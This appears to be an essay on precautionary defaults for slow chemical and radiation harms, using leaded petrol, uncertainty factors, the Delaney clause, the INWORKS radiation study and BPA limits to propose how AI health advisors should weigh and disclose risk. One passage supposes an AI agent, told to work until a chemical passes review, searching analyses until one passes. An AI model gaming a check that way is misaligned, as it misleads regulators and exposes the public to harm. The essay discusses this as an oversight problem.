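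With consent, a company could also keep coded logs of individual advice and link them to health records. Without such logs, investigators could still make a rough estimate from monthly totals by topic. If a million people asked about the preservative and 20% of them ate it only because they were reassured, the advice caused about 400 extra cancers at an excess risk of one in 500. The estimate would show whether the problem was large enough to justify a public warning or compensation.

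EPA would need to keep different records: every reference the search found, its score, the cut-off below which people stopped reading, the software version, and the staff decisions the software learned from. With these, an investigator could discover that a crucial study had been in the search results, 30 places below the cut-off. Independent auditors should periodically check that the files are complete and can still be opened. They should also hold copies, because a company may close or have reasons to get rid of an embarrassing record.

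No current rule appears to require keeping all these records for anything like 30 years. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documents for ten years, but a general chatbot that answers a question about a preservative usually falls outside that category. The US rules on high-impact tools govern how federal agencies assess and monitor them, not how long a private company keeps its models. Ordinary archive rules may require EPA to keep its final decisions but not every ranking score behind them.

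Privacy law often discourages keeping user records for decades. European rules bar companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, although they allow longer storage for research with safeguards. This is a good reason to begin with standard questions and archived models, which need not contain any user's conversations.

American law already requires companies to keep records about some chemical hazards for decades. Employers must generally keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for at least 30 years. Chemical manufacturers must also keep allegations of significant harm to employees' health for 30 years, but allegations of harm to other people for only five. Lawmakers could set a similar 30-year retention period for AI advice about chronic exposures. They would have to act soon, because a company that has deleted a model cannot recreate it when the first cancers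 appear.

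## Default rules for acting before the evidence arrives

Archived models would help investigators in 2056, but users who ask about the preservative need an answer now. An AI advisor has to assume something even when nobody knows whether a substance causes slow harm. A default is a rule fixed in advance for what to assume or do while evidence is missing, and it is precautionary if it protects people in the meantime. Regulators have relied on defaults for decades, and an advisor that calls a food "within safe limits" is repeating one of them, usually without saying so.

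### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

In February 1923 a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning after handling the concentrated additive. The makers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether to resume them. Everyone there accepted that the concentrate was dangerous, but they disagreed about the traces of lead in exhaust, which the whole population would breathe for life.

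Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the lead industry, argued that nobody should give up a product as useful as leaded petrol on the basis of opinion, and that the companies would withdraw it if anyone proved that it harmed the public. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this rule led the industry to regulate itself voluntarily. A government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no lead poisoning from petrol, and in 1926 saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that decades of wider use might turn out differently and asked for more research. For the next 40 years the industry paid for most of that research, much of it at a Cincinnati laboratory that Kehoe directed.

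Kehoe found lead even in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that a certain amount in the body was natural and harmless. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. An overseer has the same problem if the comparison group has also been eating the preservative.

The geochemist Clair Patterson found a better comparison in seawater. According to Caltech, where he worked, he and a colleague found much more lead at the surface off southern California than deeper down. That suggested a recent source, probably car exhaust. In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* quotes his warning of "severe chronic lead insult". Under Kehoe's rule, his measurements hardly counted, because they showed contamination and not illness. Patterson thought that such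 a large rise in a known poison was reason enough to act.

EPA ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973. Companies sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. EPA cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and the United States banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Herbert Needleman, who had measured lead in children's teeth, remarks in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that putting lead into petrol took two years and taking it out took 60. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

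The two defaults also differ in how easily people can reverse them. If lead had turned out to be harmless, refiners could have put it back in gasoline within months. Nobody could restore the IQ points that children had lost, and much of the lead is still in the soil beside old roads.

American law kept something close to Kehoe's default for industrial chemicals long after 1973. Rayasam, Koman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation*, explain that a 1976 law treated chemicals already on the market as safe until shown to be harmful. Over the next 40 years, EPA regulated fewer than ten of more than 86,000 chemicals. The European Union has tried the opposite default, requiring manufacturers to supply basic safety data before they can sell a chemical, but changing the burden of proof has not by itself produced the evidence. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever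 All at Once* reports that, after almost 20 years, such data are still missing for the vast majority of chemicals sold there.

### Dividing by ten

Regulators set most limits on chemicals in food using uncertainty factors. Suppose the highest dose of the preservative that does rats no visible harm is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators usually divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. They may divide by up to 10 again if the evidence has another weakness, such as a study that lasted three months instead of two years, which could reduce the limit to as little as 3.5 milligrams a day.

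Two FDA scientists proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954. It is a round number rather than a measurement, though regulators now sometimes replace part of it with data on a particular chemical. It does not guarantee zero risk. A study with 100 treated animals can miss an excess risk of up to 4.5%. If that happened and risk were proportional to dose, dividing the dose by 100 would leave an excess of 0.045%, or about one person in 2,200. The excess would be zero if the limit were below a true threshold for harm.

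Many chemicals have no animal study to start from. For these, regulators can use the threshold of toxicological concern, which is based on data from other chemicals. In 1996 Ian Munro and colleagues collected no-harm doses for 613 chemicals and sorted them into three classes by structure. In the most worrying class, 95% had a no-harm dose above 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day. For a 60-kilogram person, with the usual safety factor of 100, that gives 0.15 × 60 / 100 = 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms, a day. Regulators treat an untested chemical in this class as a low concern if people take in less than that. If its structure suggests it damages DNA, the limit is 0.15 micrograms a day, 600 times lower.

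An AI advisor could sensibly use this rule when someone asks about a trace of an untested flavouring, provided it has a reliable estimate of how much the person eats. It should not use the rule for substances that build up in the body. It should also say that about one chemical in 20 in the class is more potent than the cut-off assumes.

### A ban at any dose

The Delaney clause, part of US food law since 1958, forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, and a similar clause covers colourings. The permitted amount is zero however small the risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the FDA could not make an exception for two cosmetic dyes, although the agency had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than one in 19 billion. If every American at the time had used that dye for life, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01.

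On 15 January 2025 the FDA used the clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye, in food and in drugs that people swallow. Food companies have until January 2027 to remove it. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that, according to the FDA, does not occur in people. The agency said that the evidence did not support claims that the dye endangered people, but the law required a ban. It had ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990, 35 years before it acted on food.

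An AI advisor that cited the FDA's 2025 decision as evidence that Red No. 3 causes cancer in people would be mistaking a default rule for a finding. The best argument for such a blunt rule is that regulators can act without first agreeing on the shape of a dose curve. That is an advantage over reviews that last for decades, though the FDA still took 35 years to finish applying the rule to Red No. 3.

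### The straight line for radiation

Radiation regulators use the linear no-threshold rule, which assumes that every dose adds risk in proportion to its size. A common estimate is that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of fatal cancer. A dose of 10 millisieverts would therefore add about 0.05 percentage points, or one death per 2,000 people exposed. The rule is hard to test directly at low doses. Weinberg estimated that one such experiment would need 8 billion mice.

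The most informative test in people so far is probably INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States who wore radiation badges. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 people for an average of almost 35 years. Of these, 28,089 died of solid cancers, which are all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues. The researchers ignored each worker's most recent ten years of exposure to allow for latency. They then estimated how much the death rate rose per gray, which for this type of radiation is equivalent to a sievert:

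| Range of total dose (milligrays) | Rise in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0 to 100 | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0 to 50 | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0 to 20 | 130% | −133% to 406% |

Among workers with a recorded dose, the average was about 21 milligrays. At an increase of 52% per gray, that dose raises the solid-cancer death rate by about 1.1%. Since roughly 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, the excess risk is about 0.2 percentage points, the same as for the preservative. The study could estimate this risk only because some workers received far more than the average dose.

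The researchers did not know who smoked, so they looked for signs that smoking had confounded the results. Excluding lung cancer lowered the estimate from 52% to 46%. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause, rose by only 12% per gray, with an interval from −43% to 68%. Both results suggest that smoking explains little of the effect. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* lists a similar figure, 44% per gray, from a 2022 analysis of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. The survivors received their dose almost at once and the workers over years, so INWORKS does not support the common assumption that slow exposure is less dangerous.

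Critics have some good points. The estimate was 122% for workers hired from 1958 on but only 20% for those hired earlier, when badges were less accurate, and nobody has fully explained the gap. Using 90% intervals also makes the results look more decisive than the usual 95% intervals would. For doses up to 50 milligrays, a 95% interval would run from roughly −5% to 280%, which just includes zero. Others object that such studies assume from the start that risk rises in a straight line with dose. *A landmark contribution to radiation and cancer epidemiology*, a comment on a later INWORKS paper, calls for revisiting that assumption. Breakthrough Journal's *The Public Confidence Game* doubts that more research of this kind will settle the question, because so many people die of cancer anyway.

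Wagner, Kanter and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory go further in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (2025). They say studies have consistently failed to find significant harm below 100 millisieverts when people receive the dose slowly. That claim is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table. They propose raising the public limit from 1 to 5 millisieverts a year. Someone who received the full 5 every year for 70 years would have about a 1.8% added chance of fatal cancer if the linear rule is right, and no added chance if there is a high enough threshold.

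Their acknowledgments also thank Anthropic's Claude for help in "developing and refining portions of this report". They do not identify the portions, so readers cannot tell whether Claude helped weigh the evidence or only edited the prose. AI systems are thus already helping to write recommendations about defaults, and an overseer would want to know in more detail how they help.

### What the US review of radiation rules decided

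In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, to reconsider the linear rule and a principle built on it, that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Fortune (2026) connects the review to his plan to quadruple nuclear energy production as data centres increase demand for electricity. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC's proposal of 15 July 2026 would be the largest revision of its radiation standards since 1991.

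The NRC kept the linear rule. In its proposal, it said that no alternative has enough scientific support and cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts. The current limit allows a worker to receive 50 millisieverts in a single year, so even a threshold of 10 would not justify treating that limit as harmless.

But the NRC proposes to drop ALARA. It argues that operators and inspectors have come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and keep cutting tiny doses without a sensible stopping point. The NRC would replace ALARA with fixed steps, which Zhang (2026) describes in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. They include training for workers who may receive more than 1 millisievert a year and individual monitoring above 5. The proposal also gives an example of a reasonable cost, $5,200 for each 10 millisieverts that one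 person avoids. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that is about $10 million per cancer death prevented.

In a press release that Zhang cites, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that the change had no technical or practical basis. The saving is modest, about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry by the NRC's draft estimate. But a stated price makes visible a trade-off that ALARA left to each operator. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for its own sites, without public consultation. The NRC took comments until 31 August, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, and AIP reported that final rules were due in November 2026. ALARA remains in the NRC's regulations until a final rule takes effect.

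### Bisphenol A and the choice of endpoint

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and the linings of some cans, can pass into food. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

The agency calculated both limits by dividing a starting dose by an uncertainty factor. In 2015 it started from a dose that changed the weight of mouse kidneys, equivalent to 609 micrograms per kilogram in people, and divided by 150. In 2023 it started from a dose that increased a type of immune cell in mice, equivalent to 8.2 nanograms per kilogram in people, and divided by 50. The smaller uncertainty factor alone would have tripled the limit, so the entire drop comes from the choice of endpoint, which lowered the starting dose about 74,000-fold.

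The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed. It doubted that the change in immune cells would make people ill, and derived its own limit from sperm counts in rats:

| Assessment | Endpoint | Daily limit for a 70 kg adult (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| European agency, 2015 | Kidney weight in mice | 280 |
| European agency, 2023 | Immune cells in mice | 0.014 |
| German institute, 2023 | Sperm count in rats | 14 |

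The European Medicines Agency also objected, and the FDA still considers BPA safe at the levels found in food. An adult who takes in 7 micrograms a day is at 2.5% of the 2015 limit, half of the German limit and 500 times the 2023 limit. The immune cells are a surrogate endpoint, and nobody has shown that BPA causes disease in people by increasing them. The European Food Safety Authority, which set the 2023 limit, can reply that waiting for such proof would mean following Kehoe's rule again. An AI advisor can't settle this dispute, but it can say which limit it used and which measurement that limit depends on.

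Replacing a suspect chemical can also bring back the problem. Many companies that removed BPA switched to its close relatives bisphenol S and bisphenol F. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies and found that both were about as hormonally active as BPA. "BPA-free" on a bottle may therefore mean only that the bottle contains a less studied chemical. The European Union's later ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols that the EU classes as hazardous, in an attempt to prevent such substitutions. Rayasam and colleagues point to an EPA analysis that found that making the substitutes for one family of refrigerant gases could increase emissions of the toxic solvent carbon tetrachloride.

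### Reviews that stop when a chemical passes

A default also needs a rule for when to stop looking. In June 2026 Borst described an internal EPA training video in which Anna Lowit, a senior science adviser, told about 80 staff how to review chemicals already on the market. She told them to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative", and "when it passes, stop".

EPA has reason to hurry its chemical reviews. It had more than two dozen under way and had finished none by its legal deadline. Legal Planet estimates that reviewing all existing chemicals would take about 1,500 years, even if EPA met every deadline.

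Stopping early is sound if staff begin with pessimistic assumptions, such as everyone taking in the highest plausible amount. A chemical that passes under those assumptions would also pass a more realistic review. Lowit may well have had this in mind. Stopping early becomes a problem if the early estimates are uncertain rather than pessimistic and staff recheck only the chemicals that fail.

Suppose a chemical is harmful, but each assessment has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If staff try up to five times and stop at the first pass, the harmful chemical gets through 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time. If they plan five assessments and follow the majority, it gets through only 6% of the time. These figures assume independent errors. Real reassessments reuse much of the same data, so stopping at the first pass would create a smaller bias, but it would still favour approval.

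Researchers can also make this mistake with a harmless chemical. If they keep running studies until one finds harm at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of wrongly finding it harmful within 20 studies.

AI agents make this problem worse because they can analyse the same data in hundreds of ways in an afternoon. An agent told to keep working until the chemical passes will very likely find an analysis in which it does. An overseer should make the agent write down its method and stopping rule before it sees any results, and should keep every analysis the agent runs, including those it abandons.

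### What needless warnings cost

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including caution, because bans and warnings have risks of their own. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that people then used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather.

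Even an accurate warning can do harm. In October 1995 British drug regulators announced that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The excess risk was only about one clot per 7,000 women a year, but many women stopped taking the pill. By one widely quoted estimate, England and Wales had 13,000 additional abortions the following year. Pregnancy causes more clots than the pills did. An AI advisor that talks to millions of people could cause a scare like this much faster, so it should give excess risk before relative risk, or leave relative risk out.

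Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 early warnings that had been called false alarms for a 2013 European Environment Agency report and judged that only four, including the one that led to restrictions on saccharin, were clear cases of needless regulation. This counts against the claim that regulators constantly overreact. It does not mean that 95% of warnings are right, because many of the other 84 were still unresolved or had never led to regulation, and classifying them took judgment.

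Warnings from single studies are much less reliable. In 2013 Jonathan Schoenfeld and John Ioannidis picked 50 ingredients from a cookbook and found published studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. Of 264 such studies, 103 reported that an ingredient raised the risk and 88 that one lowered it, mostly on weak statistical evidence. The effects usually shrank or vanished when other researchers pooled the studies. Legal Planet claims that many, perhaps most, potentially harmful agents prove worse than people first suspected. Lead certainly did, but people remember it partly because the warning was right.

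### A decision rule for an AI advisor

An advisor can weigh a possible harm against the cost of avoiding it. Let p be the probability that the exposure is harmful, Δ the excess risk if it is, and L the healthy years lost per case. The average gain from avoiding the exposure is

p × Δ × L

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the preservative adds 0.2 percentage points of cancer risk, and each cancer shortens life by ten years. Avoiding it would then add an expected 0.10 × 0.002 × 10 = 0.002 years of life, or about 0.7 days, per person. The advisor should recommend avoiding the preservative if the burden of doing so is smaller than that gain. The number of users who follow the advice hardly affects this decision, because the advice has no effect on those who ignore it, apart from any worry it causes.

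A gain of 0.7 days spread over 40 years is about four seconds a day. Choosing a different loaf from the same shelf might take less time than that, but reading every label would take more. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, the gain is worth $200 over a lifetime, or $5 a year, which would not pay for a switch to more expensive food.

The preservative may also prevent food poisoning. If avoiding it gave a person a one in 20,000 chance of dying 40 years early, the expected loss would be 40/20,000, or 0.002 years (about 0.7 days), which would cancel the gain exactly. Switching to a related preservative with an 8% chance of being equally harmful would also reduce the gain, from 0.7 days to about 0.15.

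The 10% is the least certain number. At 1%, avoidance breaks even at under two hours, and at 50%, at almost four days. A panel could start from how often similar chemicals have proved harmful and then adjust for the evidence. For example, the study that found equal cancer rates in groups of 10,000 people should lower the 10% only to about 8%, because it could easily have missed a harm of this size. An advisor that treats the study as proof of safety is in effect setting p to zero, as Kehoe did. The Delaney clause, by contrast, leaves out the burden of avoidance.

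If each substance an advisor warns about has a 10% chance of being harmful, about nine out of ten warnings would concern harmless substances, even though each warning was reasonable when the advisor gave it. The advisor should therefore present its advice as an easy precaution rather than an alarm.

The rule treats one large harm like many small ones, which is debatable. If a million people eat the preservative, the expected number of extra cancers is 200, but the actual number will be either 2,000 or none. An agency could reasonably demand more caution when a whole population shares an exposure and nobody can undo it, as with lead in soil. For one person choosing bread, the expected harm seems a good enough guide.

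### Who should set the default, and how an advisor should disclose it

An AI company is badly placed to choose these numbers alone. Users tend to prefer reassurance, which pushes p down, while fear of lawsuits encourages warnings about everything. A company's choice would also affect far more people than any one doctor's. Regulators have more legitimacy, but political orders can change their defaults, as the 2025 order on radiation was meant to do.

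Scientists could estimate p and Δ, and a public body could decide how much caution to apply after publishing its reasons and taking comments, as the NRC did. The advisor would use those values unless a user asked for different ones. An adult who loves cured ham may accept more risk for himself, but he should not be able to lower the caution the advisor applies to his child's food or to a solvent his neighbours will breathe.

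Disclosure can be short. An advisor asked about the preservative could say that nobody has shown that it causes cancer, that the one study of people could have missed a few extra cases per 1,000, and that the official limit is a dose from a rat study divided by 100. It could add that avoiding the preservative is sensible if it is easy but not worth much trouble. For BPA, it should also say that European and German authorities set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. Users who want the numbers behind the advice should be able to see p and the cost of avoidance, along with who set each value and when.

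An overseer can test whether an advisor keeps its defaults separate from the evidence by asking it twice about the risk of a CT scan, telling it to assume the linear rule the first time and a threshold the second. The estimated risk and perhaps the recommendation should change, but the account of what INWORKS found should not. If the advisor describes the study as weaker when told to assume a threshold, it is letting the default distort its account of the evidence.
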